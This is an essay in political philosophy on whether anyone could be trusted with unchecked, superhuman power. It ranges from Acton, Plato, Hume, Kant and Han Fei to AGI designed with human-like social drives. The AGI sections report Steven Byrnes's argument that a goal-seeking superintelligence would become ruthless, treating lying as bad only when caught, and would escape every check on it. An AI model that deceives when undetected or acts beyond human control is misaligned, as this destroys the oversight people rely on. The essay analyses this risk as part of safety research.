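# Whether any human disposition can be trusted with superhuman power

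## The question, and what would count as an answer

Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, wrote that absolute power corrupts absolutely in a private letter about church history on 5 April 1887. He was writing to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who was partway through a history of the papacy. People now cite the saying in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some researchers hope to build a machine with humanlike motives, and such a machine might become too powerful for anyone to stop. If unchecked power corrupts everyone who holds it, that machine would be dangerous however kind the people it was modelled on.

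The quarrel behind the letter began with Acton's review of the third and fourth volumes of Creighton's history, written for Creighton's own journal. In his covering letter Acton described the article as "the work of an enemy", which *Acton on Moral Judgements in History* (1907) calls curiously naïve. By April, the letters in *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* show, the dispute had widened to whether historians should judge popes and kings more gently than other people. Creighton thought they should, up to a point, because anyone engaged in great affairs represented an institution as well as himself, and that called for special consideration. Acton was amazed that Creighton, as he read him, had even presented the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened. He replied that from Innocent III to the time of Hus, popes had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and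 laws, and had inflicted death, as far as they could, on everybody who resisted it.

Chadwick (1986) recounts how Acton and the French bishop Dupanloup joined the Catholic campaign in Rome in 1869–70 to stop the declaration of papal infallibility, and how their friendship ended when Dupanloup submitted to the decree. An essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review describes Acton as a lifelong liberal who saw the state as the chief threat to liberty and wanted law and independent institutions to limit its power.

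Acton answered Creighton's leniency with a rule of his own. Historians should presume against the holders of power, and more strongly the more power they held, because the law could not reach such people and historians had to make up for that. He then wrote the famous sentence: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." People who quote it often drop "tends to", which loses the distinction between ordinary power, which tends to corrupt, and absolute power, which is certain to. Acton kept that distinction in the next sentence, where he wrote of "the tendency or the certainty of corruption by authority".

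Acton listed sixteen people, including Luther, Calvin, Henry VIII, Philip II, Elizabeth, Cromwell and Louis XIV, as instances of what he called a "dogma", the general wickedness of men in authority. He gave no count of rulers, and his letter did not compare these people with what they had been before they ruled, or with others who might have ruled instead. His way of judging people also biases the result against rulers. In a postscript of maxims, he wrote that the final judgment on a person depends on the worst action, and that a good cause proves less in a man's favour than a bad cause proves against him. By that rule, anyone who takes more decisions, with more lives at stake, will look worse even if his character never changes. A king, for example, signs death warrants, which a farmer never has the chance to do. Acton's generalisation is worth a good deal because he was very well read,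 but he did not test it.

Creighton conceded much of this. He agreed that the morality of men in power is "almost always lower than the morality of the mass of men", and he called them "sorely tempted by the possession of power". Both men thought that the powerful behave worse than others, but they disagreed about why and about how much blame the powerful deserve. Creighton also remarked, almost in passing, that there is generally a fixed point below which rulers cannot sink with impunity.

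Superhuman power takes that floor away. A check is anything that lets others stop, punish, remove or outvote the holder of power. Power is superhuman when it is so great that no person, group or institution could resist or remove its holder. The popes and kings Acton wrote about had far less power than that. He tells of a pope who induced an Italian government to offer a reward for killing some subjects who had escaped, presumably Protestants. Nobody claimed the money, and a papal minister wrote that the Holy Father was getting impatient. The pope needed somebody willing to kill for him, but a holder of superhuman power would not. That holder might be a machine, or a person with an obedient machine that could act without other people's cooperation.

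### Four ways for power to go wrong

Rulers do harm for reasons that have little in common, and some of these reasons already appear separately in the letters of Acton and Creighton. Acton wrote that "great men are almost always bad men", even when they have only influence, and that holding office corrupts them further.

Corruption in the strict sense is a change for the worse in the holder's motives or conduct, caused by holding power. A governor might read every petition in her first year but, by her tenth, have gone so long without being contradicted that she mistakes her own convenience for the public good. Such a governor needs a shorter term or a colleague with the authority to refuse her. Choosing a governor more carefully would not help, because she was a good one when she took office.

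Selection is the tendency of some kinds of people to seek or win power more than others. Suppose two brothers claim a throne, and only one is willing to murder the other. The murderer becomes king, and the chroniclers record one more cruel king, though holding power did not make him cruel. Short terms would only bring the next murderer to power sooner. The remedy is to choose rulers differently, for instance by lot, so that ruthlessness gives no advantage.

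In disclosure, power lets a person act on motives he already had. For example, a bookkeeper might stay honest for twenty years under a strict auditor, then become the auditor and start to steal. His record proved little about his motives, because he earned it while someone could catch him stealing. Unless the employer kept a second auditor, the only protection was to find out what the bookkeeper did when he believed nobody was looking.

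People with good motives can still do harm through honest error. Creighton's example was persecutors who conscientiously believed that heresy threatened society, much as Englishmen once believed that sheep stealing deserved hanging. Such people may be guilty, he wrote, of "an intellectual mistake, not necessarily of a moral crime". More zeal for the public good would only have made them more thorough. They needed better information, critics they could not silence, and penalties that a later generation could undo. Acton had little patience with appeals to honest error, and another of his maxims is that historians overrate unconscious error and underrate sin. Creighton himself gave up one of his cases. He had excused Sixtus IV's recognition of the Spanish Inquisition as official routine, but ended by writing, "I think he knew better."

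That retreat shows how hard it is to tell these failures apart from outside. If Elizabeth did ask a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart, as Acton had heard, the act alone cannot show whether the throne had changed her or only given her the means. Better evidence can narrow the possibilities. When chance decides who gets power, selection for ambition cannot explain the abuse. Corruption and disclosure are harder to distinguish, but timing helps. Someone who abuses an office on the first day probably brought the motive along, while someone who gets worse year after year, and stays worse after leaving, has probably changed. What a ruler does on learning the truth helps identify honest error.

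Of these remedies, only the checks answer the complaint that such power is a form of domination. You are dominated when someone could interfere with you at will, whether or not they do. A slave whose master never raises a hand still has to hope that the master's mood will last. Evidence about the master's character would not change the mind of anyone who thinks domination is wrong in itself, as republican political theorists do. It matters to people who would tolerate a good master if every alternative were worse.

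### How the question reaches AI

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly all of it. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AGI that would work like a human brain, distinguishes two ways of giving such a machine acceptable motives. For a "controlled" AGI, the designers decide what it should try to do, such as design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects or do whatever its user asks, and they build it to try to do that. For a "social-instinct" AGI, they work out the innate drives behind human altruism, which Byrnes places in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and install an edited version. The machine then forms its own goals through experience, as a child does. Designers would trust a controlled AGI because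 they know its goals, but they would know only the process that produced a social-instinct AGI's goals, so their trust in it would rest on what people with such drives are like.

Byrnes looks to human drives because he expects machines without them to be much worse. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI able to build companies or invent new sciences on its own has only two workable ways to choose its actions. It can imitate people, which he thinks gives today's language models almost all their abilities. Or it can have desires about the future and search for whatever actions fulfil them. That kind of search turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes thinks only search can take a machine far beyond what people already know, so he expects a superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone learns how to prevent it. People are the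 exception because evolution gave them social instincts.

His account of language models is open to dispute. One reader commented on the essay that developers now train these models with a growing share of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The reader added that an optimist could expect a model built on imitating humans to keep human-like goals as it grows more capable. If the optimist is right, human character matters for those machines too.

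In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes picks out two human drives to copy in AGI. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" applies when the other person is thinking about you, and makes their admiration feel good and their contempt feel bad. He believes it grows over time into pride in being honest or helpful. He would leave out the drives behind spite and picking fights. He hopes that if people can do things that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too. But the people who have done good so far lived among others of roughly equal strength who could catch and shame them, and an AGI with superhuman power would not.

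Byrnes worries about this, and he looks for the answer partly in himself. When he feels tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. He then imagines a pessimist and an optimist arguing about whether this restraint would survive in a superintelligence. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence could make its lies practically impossible to discover, so it would never imagine getting caught and nothing would hold it back. The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the listener would hardly mind, yet will happily annoy people with an opinion he is sure of. On this reading, he is protecting his view of himself as an honest man, which a lie would damage even if nobody found out. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this sort can survive an extreme imbalance of power, "but it's not automatic". One scrupulous man's introspection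 is weak evidence, and he grants that he may not be typical. Evidence about other people can also be relevant, but applying it to an AGI would require a further argument, since no AGI will resemble a person in every respect.

### Two claims to test

A disposition is a lasting set of motives and habits that shapes what someone does across situations. One claim is that every human disposition fails once the checks on power are gone. The rival claim is that many would not fail. Both claims would be false if only a handful of people could hold such power safely.

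Failure here means doing grave and lasting wrong to the people in one's power. Acton's rule that the worst action settles the verdict is more reasonable for a ruler whom nobody can remove, because nobody else could repair the damage, than for a king who ruled well for forty years, where it seems harsh. Long tenure also makes the standard harder to meet. If a ruler has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing something ruinous and irreversible, the chance of getting through a century without it is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, because the ruler grows wiser or calmer, the yearly risks never add up to more than 2 per cent, however long the reign lasts. How good someone is at the start may therefore matter less than whether power makes that person better or worse.

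A single clear counterexample would refute the claim that every disposition fails. Strictly speaking, there can't be one yet, because nobody has held superhuman power, and the nearest cases are open to dispute. Byrnes's optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew, the leader of Singapore, who had a great deal of power for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, "stayed pretty sane and humble", but admits that this power was not absolute. The strongest evidence would be someone who held great power for a long time, stood to gain by abusing it, had little to fear from doing so, and still did not, especially if others in the same office did. With enough such cases, defenders of the claim would have to explain why absolute power would corrupt people who had stayed uncorrupted as their power became nearly absolute.

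The claim that many people could be trusted is about a proportion, so a few admirable rulers cannot establish it. The best evidence would come from people who never fought for their position. If ordinary people who came into power by chance usually treated others worse, and grew worse as their power grew, that would count against the claim. Its defenders could still blame fear, since most tyrants had rivals who meant to overthrow them, but not if people whose power was secure declined in the same way. If instead rulers' worst acts came mainly from fear of losing the throne, or from the ruthlessness it took to win it, Acton's list of names would be weak evidence of what most people would do with power they had not fought for and could not lose.

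## The case that no one can be trusted with unchecked power

Acton supported his "dogma" about the wickedness of powerful men with a list of names. Several philosophers reached much the same conclusion and gave reasons for it, which are more useful here because they can apply to people who have never held such power.

### Plato's second best

Plato was more wary of power in *Laws*, a late dialogue, than in the *Republic*, where he proposed that philosophers should rule. In *Laws*, three old men plan a constitution for a new colony in Crete. An unnamed Athenian, who leads the conversation, says that too much power does harm, just as too much sail harms a ship and too much food harms a body. In R. G. Bury's 1926 translation, he says that no mortal soul, when "young and irresponsible" (answerable to nobody), could hold the highest position on earth without filling up with folly and making its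 closest friends hate it.

The Athenian's evidence is a partly legendary history of three Greek kingdoms. The kings of Argos and Messene had sworn to respect the laws, but they put themselves above them and ruined their states. Sparta survived, he says, because its power was divided. Two kings shared the throne, a council of twenty-eight elders had as much power as the kings in the most important matters, and a board of officials called ephors, chosen almost by lot, provided a further check. He thinks a competent lawgiver would never have relied on an oath to restrain a young man with the power to become a tyrant.

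The word "young" leaves open the possibility that an older ruler could do better, but Plato drops the qualification when the Athenian tells a myth about the god Cronus. Cronus knew that any human given unaccountable control of all human affairs would become proud and unjust. Just as people do not put oxen in charge of oxen or goats in charge of goats, Cronus did not put humans in charge of cities. He appointed daemons, a better race, who gave their subjects peace and justice. The Athenian says that in the present age people should obey law instead, because law comes from reason, the immortal part of them, and that magistrates should serve the law.

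Plato gives the argument behind the myth when he explains why people need laws. A ruler must first understand that politics should put the public interest ahead of private interests, which is hard enough, and then act on it. The Athenian says that a man could grasp this principle fully and still fail to live by it once he was an autocrat who answered to nobody. His mortal nature would push him to seek pleasure and avoid pain until he put both ahead of justice, and his mind would darken. More knowledge would not save him, because he already understood the principle when he took power. Power would first reveal desires he had all along, which only accountability had held back. It would then corrupt him as those desires weakened his grasp of the principle.

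Plato says that a man whom divine grace had given the right nature would need no laws over him, because no law is mightier than knowledge. But he thinks such a nature exists nowhere "except in small degree", so cities must settle for law, even though a general rule cannot fit every case. Elsewhere in the dialogue, the Athenian says that the best state begins when the greatest power and wisdom meet in one person. He also praises two Persian kings, Cyrus and Darius, for giving their subjects some freedom or equality, and blames their sons' failures on a pampered upbringing. Plato's view that exceptions are very rare is a reasonable basis for drafting a constitution, but it does not establish that every human disposition would fail.

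### Planning for knaves

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave who cares only for his private interest, and should arrange things so that this interest leads him to serve the public. His argument does not depend on good people being rare. He found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics, which is false in fact", and gave two explanations. Concern for their honour restrains people in private life, but a man acting for his party can count on his own side to applaud whatever he does to help it, and soon learns to ignore everyone else. An assembly also decides by majority, so when self-interest sways most of the members, the whole body acts as if none of them were honest.

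The point about majorities does not apply to a sole ruler, who has no colleagues to outvote him, though a court full of admirers could weaken his sense of honour just as a party would. Hume also worried that no constitution can fix the right amount of power for a king in advance, because kings differ in ambition, courage and ability, and power that is too little for one may be too much for another. In a large assembly those differences roughly even out.

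Hume's reason for planning around knaves applies to any ruler. If people's only security is the good will of their rulers, he wrote, they have no security at all. He could believe this and still think most people honest. If nine people in ten would rule well, and twenty people in succession hold an office with no checks, the chance that all twenty rule well is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. It may be worth hampering eighteen good rulers to stop two bad ones. Alexander Hamilton, a framer of the American constitution, later adopted Hume's maxim. It suits people in his position, who make rules for officials they will never meet. It is less useful for judging a particular person whose character is well known, and it gives no reason to think that power would turn that person into a knave.

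Hume also thought the House of Commons could have stripped the king of all his powers by refusing him money, and so taken absolute power for itself. Cicero or Tacitus, he thought, would have predicted that it would. He believed it did not because enough members wanted the offices the king could give them, and these members, together with the honest ones, protected the constitution. Superhuman power would remove most of that restraint, because its holder would not depend on anyone else for what he wanted.

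### Judgment, and the master's master

Immanuel Kant thought that power damages judgment as well as conduct. In the *Secret Article for Perpetual Peace*, which he added to his essay on peace when it was reprinted in 1796, he wrote that nobody should wish for philosophers to become kings, because the possession of power "inevitably corrupts the untrammeled judgment of reason". Kant allowed no exceptions, whereas Acton later wrote only that power "tends to" corrupt. On Kant's view, a philosopher who became king would lose the judgment that had seemed to qualify him, even if he still meant well. Kant says little about how this happens. He comes closest when he describes the lawyer, who carries the scales and the sword of justice and is tempted to throw the sword into the scale when it does not sink the way he wishes. A ruler can likewise use force to win any argument, which gives him less need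 to be right.

Kant's remedy was to let philosophers speak openly and have rulers listen, without making the rulers admit that they needed advice. Zhao reports in *Kant on the Political Obligation of Philosophers* (2025) that scholars disagree about how serious he was. One calls the article proposing this only a jest, while others find a real defence of free speech under the irony. If Kant meant it, he cannot have thought that power destroys a ruler's judgment completely, because a king with no judgment left could not tell good advice from bad. Zhao reads the article as a first step towards a republic in which public discussion in effect makes the laws and the ruler carries them out. On this reading, Kant hoped to move decisions away from people whose judgment had been spoiled by power.

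Twelve years earlier, Kant had argued in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* that the problem of government has no complete solution. He thought man needs a master because he wants laws for everyone but exempts himself when he can. The master must also be human, though, so he needs a master too. Electing a group of rulers does not help, since each of them will abuse his freedom if nobody stands above him. Because these rulers must be human, unlike the herdsmen Plato's Cronus could choose, Kant wrote that nobody can build anything perfectly straight from wood as crooked as humanity.

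Kant's argument is a good one against trying to make one unchecked ruler safe by placing another above him. It is weaker against a group of officials who can each stop the others, because then nobody is at the top. Kant also assumes the point in dispute, that everyone without a master will abuse his freedom. He supports this with a remark about the selfish impulses of animals.

### The sincere revolutionary

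In 2008 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested where such impulses might come from, and why good people would not notice them in themselves. Among our ancestors, he reasoned, men who used power to take more wives and to give their own children more of the meat left more descendants. A man who announced this plan would not have become chief, and hiding it was risky because people are imperfect liars. A man had a better chance if he sincerely believed that the current leaders were corrupt and that the good of the tribe required their overthrow, because his sincerity won him support. Once he was chief, he came to enjoy power. Holding on to it seemed best for the tribe, extra wives seemed a fair reward for his work, and his children seemed to deserve more than other people's. He came to resemble the men he had overthrown, and eventually a younger idealist denounced him.

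People inherit desires that once led to more children without necessarily wanting more children, just as someone can enjoy sugar without thinking about surviving a famine. Yudkowsky's revolutionary likewise has no secret plan, and his taste for power stays dormant until he has some, so he could search his conscience beforehand and find nothing wrong. Unlike Plato's autocrat, who understood the public good and then abandoned it, he may go on believing that he serves it. If Yudkowsky is right, neither a candidate's sincerity nor his confidence in himself is good evidence of how he would rule.

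Yudkowsky thought he had felt the temptation to abuse power himself. A reporter had written an unfair article about him, and while drafting his own account he realised that he could give only his side of the story and nobody would challenge it. The thought alone gave him a surge of pleasure that he compared to the high of discovery. He recognised it and sat still, and it went away after a few minutes. He concluded that people can resist the temptation, so he did not believe that every disposition must fail.

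Yudkowsky advised even people who had resisted the temptation of power not to decide that they could now safely be wise tyrants for the good of all. They should look for ways to avoid seizing power. His model was George Washington, whose triumph, he thought, was refusing a crown rather than ruling well. He admitted that someone might, in theory, have no ethical choice except to take the crown, but said that anyone who claimed to be in that position should face heavy scepticism. One reader supported this scepticism by arguing that people who know about a temptation like to collect stories of the times they resisted it, and that a chief may have dozens of such stories while he abuses his power.

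Another reader asked why, if power corrupts everyone, you should leave it to somebody who has never heard of the danger. The reader answered that refusing power can sometimes keep anyone from getting it, as Washington's refusal did. The case for refusing power is much weaker when someone worse is sure to take it.

Yudkowsky expected people to call his account a just-so story, an explanation made up to fit the facts. He replied that people plainly do enjoy power over others, and he asked doubters for a better explanation. One reader suggested that children and animals test what they can get away with and learn to repeat whatever brings a satisfying response, so they could come to enjoy power without any special instinct for it. Another reader doubted that revolutionaries change as much as Yudkowsky supposed. Before he had any power, Stalin might already have agreed that communism was worth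 sending many opponents to labour camps, in which case power only let him act on that belief.

Yudkowsky himself thought another objection was more important. Hunter-gatherer bands seem to have kept any one man from rising far above the rest. If no leader could take many wives or most of the meat, natural selection had little chance to favour men who would do so. A defender could answer that an appetite shaped by small advantages might become excessive when large ones appeared, just as a taste for sugar that evolved when sugar was scarce leads people to overeat when it is plentiful. This is possible, but it means the theory predicts little about what a ruler of millions would do.

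Hitler and Stalin are also hard to explain on Yudkowsky's account. One critic pointed out that they had nearly total power and spent very little of it on luxury. They used it to get more power and to hurt vaguely defined enemies. The critic thought the account fitted Mao better. Yudkowsky could say that Hitler and Stalin enjoyed power itself, but he would still need another explanation for their hatred of their enemies, which did far more harm than any ruler's greed for wives and meat. His warning about sincerity is easier to defend because it does not depend on evolution, only on people being unable to foresee how they will respond to a position they have never held.

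### The kind master

Washington refused a crown, but he held over his slaves the kind of power he would not take over his fellow citizens. The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to his position however kind a master he was. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) builds a theory of freedom on the republican complaint about domination, which he traces to ancient Rome. A master can interfere with your choices without using force, by attaching a penalty to one of your options or deceiving you about it.

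Pettit imagines a doorkeeper who leaves a set of doors open but could shut any of them. People can walk through whichever door they like, but only because the doorkeeper lets them. He makes the same point about a husband whose society gives him powers that his wife lacks, and an employer who can fire people at will. The husband or employer may be generous and may even wish not to have the power, but the wife or employee still depends on that goodwill lasting. A better disposition would make interference less likely, but the power to interfere would remain.

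Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, separates two complaints you can have when someone has power over you. The first is that he might use it, which should worry you more the likelier it is. The second is that you are under his power at all, and this complaint remains however unlikely he is to use it. The two are easy to confuse because republican thinkers, who object to being under another's power, have usually also feared that power corrupts.

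Not everyone will be persuaded by a complaint that would remain even if the master were certain never to interfere. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who observes that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that each is wrong for several reasons. The example of the kind master is therefore uncertain evidence for the complaint. Real masters die, go bankrupt or lose their tempers, and a reader who pities the slave may be responding to those risks. If so, the reader's feeling that something is wrong is partly a judgment about whether the master can be trusted.

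Niko Kolodny objects that on this view nobody could ever escape domination, because whatever checks you set up, some group of people could always band together against you and so would have power over you. In the paper, Pettit replies that a group which might form is different from one that already exists and knows its strength. Hostile customers in a café dominate a newcomer if they know they would back each other, but strangers who have never thought of combining do not. Without this distinction, replacing a ruler with a set of checks would achieve little, because the people doing the checking would dominate everyone in his place.

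Pettit thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Although he thinks the prospect of being shunned may sometimes be enough to hold back a rich neighbour, a ruler with superhuman power could ignore it.

The daemons in Plato's myth are rulers of this kind. They are just, and their subjects are happy and at peace. They should satisfy someone who asks only whether power is in safe hands, but they could not satisfy Pettit, because their subjects live like well-kept cattle and could do nothing if the daemons changed their minds. Because he objects to the legitimacy of such rule, evidence that some people would rule as well as the daemons would not answer him, and his objection does not support the claim that all people would rule badly.

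## The case for rule by the wise

Plato argued in the *Republic* that a city could raise people fit to govern it by their own judgment, though he later settled for law in the *Laws*. Socrates, his spokesman in the *Republic*, builds the case from four premises.

### Ruling as a skill

The first premise is that ruling is a skill, and that anyone who practises a skill properly works for the good of whoever it serves. A doctor, as a doctor, aims at the patient's health, and a ruler, as a ruler, at the good of his subjects. Socrates later compares Athens to a ship. The owner, who stands for the people, is big and strong but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors, who stand for the politicians, fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says that steering can be taught. They drug the owner, feast on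 the stores and praise as a navigator whoever is best at getting control. They dismiss the one man who has studied the winds and stars as a useless stargazer.

Next, Socrates says that the skill requires knowledge of the good. Someone who cannot define the good and defend the definition against every objection has only opinions about it and about any particular good thing. A general, for example, might know how to win a war but not whether winning it would be good.

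Few people can acquire this knowledge. It takes courage, a good memory, quickness and a love of truth, and Socrates thinks that most people born with these gifts go wrong. He compares them to vigorous seeds, which suffer more in bad soil than weak ones do, and he believes that great crimes come from strong natures with a bad upbringing. If he is right, mistakes are dangerous, because the people who could become the best rulers could also become the worst.

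Finally, those few do not want to rule. Good people would be ashamed to govern for money or honour, so they take office only to avoid being governed by somebody worse. In a city of good people, Socrates says, everyone would compete to stay out of office. Philosophers are especially reluctant because they have found a better life in study. The city may fairly compel them, since it educated them. Socrates concludes that cities will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers become kings or kings take up philosophy.

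The comparison with medicine does not show that a skilled ruler is safe. A doctor who knows how to cure also knows how to poison, and Socrates remarks early in the *Republic* that whoever is best at guarding money is also best at stealing it. The philosopher's knowledge of the good must be what makes him safe. Plato believed that a person who truly had this knowledge would love the good and have little appetite left for other people's property, but he no longer relied on this by the time he wrote the *Laws*.

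Choosing rulers who are reluctant to rule would keep out a man who murders his brother for a throne. But their reluctance does not show what they will be like after ten years in office, and ambitious people can pretend to be reluctant once they learn that the city rewards it.

### Gyges's ring

Plato's brother Glaucon challenges Socrates with a theory he says he does not believe but would like to hear refuted. In this theory, people would most like to do wrong and get away with it, and least like to suffer wrong without being able to take revenge. Since most are too weak to count on getting away with wrongdoing, they agree to a compromise, which they call justice.

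To show that nobody keeps this bargain willingly, Glaucon tells of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges, who served the king of Lydia. The shepherd took a gold ring from a corpse in a chasm opened by an earthquake, and later discovered that turning its setting towards his palm made him invisible. He then arranged to go to court as a messenger, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the kingdom. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would do the same.

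Plato's Glaucon calls this "a great proof", but he has only told a story and asked his listeners to agree about how others would behave. If he is right, the ring disclosed a disposition the shepherd already had, since he set out for the court as soon as he knew that it worked. The ring also gives less than superhuman power, because an invisible man still has to hide and sleep, and the shepherd needed an accomplice.

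Socrates spends most of the remaining dialogue on his reply. He argues that reason governs appetite and temper in a just person, while a tyrant who can take whatever he wants is a slave to the worst part of himself and the most miserable of men. He concludes that a person does best to be just with or without the ring. This gives the wearer a good reason to behave well, but it does not show that many wearers would recognize it. Plato also took elaborate precautions with his own rulers.

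### Bringing up a guardian

Plato calls these rulers guardians. Examiners watch them from childhood to see whether they keep the conviction that they must do what is best for the city, and the last test comes at fifty. Socrates says people can lose a conviction through time, clever argument, pain, pleasure or fear. The examiners therefore expose the young to frightening and pleasant things, much as trainers lead colts towards noise to see whether they shy.

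Those chosen at twenty spend ten years drawing together the mathematical subjects they learned as children. At thirty, the best of them begin five years of dialectic, the discipline of testing ideas by question and answer. Socrates keeps it from younger people because they treat refutation as a game and end up distrusting everything they once believed. The candidates then spend fifteen years in military commands and junior offices, where they face further tests. At fifty, those who have passed every test come to know the good itself. From then on, they spend most of their time on philosophy and take turns governing.

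Plato supplements this education with limits on how guardians live. They may own nothing beyond necessities, and anyone may walk into their houses and storerooms. The other citizens give them food as wages, with nothing left over at the end of the year. They eat together like soldiers and may not touch gold or silver. McDavid argues in *The Psychology of Money in Plato's Republic* that several of Socrates's conclusions stem from fear of what money could do to the best citizens of the best city. Socrates compares bad guardians to sheepdogs that turn on the flock like wolves because of hunger or poor discipline. He says guardians will become the "enemies and masters" of their fellow citizens if they acquire land and money of their own.

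Guardians have no private families either. They hold partners and children in common so that, as Plato puts it, they all call the same things "mine" and have nothing to quarrel over. Aristotle, Plato's student, replied that wickedness causes such quarrels, not the lack of common ownership. He also expected the guardians and the other citizens to become two hostile camps in one city. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, answered in a note that this second objection assumes Plato's precautions against that danger will fail.

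Plato was less confident than Shorey's answer suggests. When Glaucon says that the guardians have surely had a good education, Socrates replies that he and Glaucon cannot properly affirm that, only that the guardians must have the right education, "whatever it is". Some institutions produce the guardians' virtue, and others protect it. The guardians' doors are open to everyone, which is almost the opposite of having a ring of invisibility. The *Republic* therefore gives little support to the idea that a wise person would stay good if left alone with power. Even these restraints depend on the guardians' consent, because the farmers and craftsmen who feed them have no army, and nobody else could stop the guardians from moving into better houses.

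### Sages and mediocre kings

Confucian philosophers also hoped for a ruler of exceptional virtue. Mencius, writing in the fourth century BC, thought that everyone has the beginnings of goodness, because anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity. He reminded King Xuan of Qi that the king had once spared an ox because he could not bear its frightened look, and told him that a man who could pity an ox could pity his people. A sage king extends that feeling to everyone he rules. Mencius's models were Yao and Shun, legendary kings who each passed over a son and left the throne to a worthier man. But he also held that a ruler who violated humanity and justice was no longer a true king, so those who killed the tyrant Zhou had punished an ordinary man, not murdered their sovereign.

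Xunzi, writing in the following century, thought that human nature is bad and that people become good through long practice in ritual and study. In his view, even a sage starts with the same nature as everyone else. He still held that only a sage was fit to be king, because good laws achieve nothing unless the right person applies them. Like Plato's guardians, his sage needs training to become good, and Xunzi credited earlier sages with inventing that training.

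Han Fei is traditionally considered a student of Xunzi, but he rejected the hope for rule by the wise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy*, a chapter of the book named after him defends and improves an earlier thinker's ideas about positional power, the power that belongs to an office, whoever holds it. A critic in the chapter objects that most people are unworthy, so giving them such power is like giving wings to a tiger.

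Han Fei answers that sages like Yao and tyrants like Jie appear once in a thousand generations. Nearly every ruler falls in between, and he is writing for those. If such a ruler keeps his position and holds to the law, the state will be in good order. A state that gives up law to wait for a sage will have a thousand generations of disorder for one of order, while relying on law reverses the ratio, with disorder coming only when a tyrant like Jie takes the throne. He compares waiting for a sage to telling a starving man to hold out for fine grain and meat.

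Han Fei's calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the state can recover from a tyrant. A thousand good generations outweigh a bad one only if people survive the bad one. The second is that a mediocre ruler will keep to the law, though Han Fei's laws mainly restrain ministers and nobody can enforce them against the king. Schneider, in *Where Hanfei Errs*, argues that Han Fei only moved the difficulty from ethics to practice, because the king no longer has to be good but does have to run the state correctly. Running it takes constant suspicion. *A mediocre ruler must rule* (2025) notes that Han Fei's analogies present the ruler as paranoid. It is hard to believe that most people of middling talent could keep that up for a lifetime.

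### Law, crowds and Popper's question

In the third book of his *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether the best man or the best laws should govern. He thought law had an advantage over any ruler, even a sage, because it lacks the passions found in every human soul. Putting a man in charge, he says, adds a wild beast, since desire and anger distort the judgment of even the best rulers.

The best argument for rule by the wise over rule by law is that law cannot fit every case, as Plato admitted. Nobody would want a doctor who treated every patient strictly from a textbook. Aristotle answered that doctors have no reason to harm their patients out of favouritism, whereas people in office often act from spite or to please their friends. He added that sick doctors call in other doctors because they cannot judge their own illness well.

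Where the law gives no answer, Aristotle inclined towards letting many people decide. He argued that a crowd is harder to corrupt than one man, as a large quantity of water is harder to spoil than a small one, and that anger can ruin one man's judgment but is unlikely to mislead everyone at once. Later mathematics supports him, provided that people judge independently. If each of 101 such people has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If one speech has swayed them all, they may do no better than a single person. Plato had reason to fear this, since an Athenian jury of several hundred had condemned Socrates to death. Aristotle limited his own argument to free men who never acted against the law except where it fell short. He also allowed that if someone surpassed all the others together in virtue, the others should obey him willingly,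 as they would a god among men.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that "who should rule?" is the wrong question to start with. It invites the answer "the best" or "the wisest", which nobody can object to but which leaves a state unprepared for any other kind of ruler. He proposed asking instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought rulers had rarely been above average in morals or intellect and had often been below it.

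A defender of Plato can reply that institutions are only as good as the people in them. Popper agreed, and compared institutions to fortresses, which need good soldiers as well as a good design. A constitution will not stop a president if the judges are cowards and the generals obey him anyway. Popper's question also applies only if somebody can limit the damage a ruler does. Nobody could limit a ruler with superhuman power, so the only choices left would be whether anyone should have that power and who. Plato's question would then matter again, though Popper's concern about bad rulers would still be a good reason to prevent that situation from arising.

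### Finding the wise, and replacing them

Even if wise people exist, others have to identify them. Passengers who cannot navigate can still judge a pilot by whether his ships arrive. Rulers are harder to judge because people disagree about what a ruler should aim for, and on Plato's account, those who lack knowledge of the good cannot check whether someone else has it. His best answer is to test character instead, since people don't need philosophy to notice that a man took a bribe or ran away. But candidates know they are being watched and can fake good character. The perfectly unjust man Glaucon describes, who keeps a reputation for justice all his life, would pass every such test.

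The wise are harder to identify when they are rare. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is fit to rule, and a test passes 95 per cent of the fit and 5 per cent of the unfit. Only about 16 per cent of those who pass will be fit, because the unfit are far more numerous. A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would raise the figure to about 78 per cent, which is why decades of varied testing make sense. This second calculation fails if a talent for seeming good helps the same unfit people pass every test.

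The next difficulty is succession. In the *Republic*, the rulers must examine every child and send any of their own sons who lack the right nature to work as farmers or craftsmen. Plato did not expect this to last. Benjamin Jowett says in the introduction to his translation, *The Republic of Plato*, that such a state "is hardly to be realized in this world and quickly degenerates". Aristotle doubted that a king who could leave the throne to his children would ever refuse to, because he thought this would take more virtue than human nature has.

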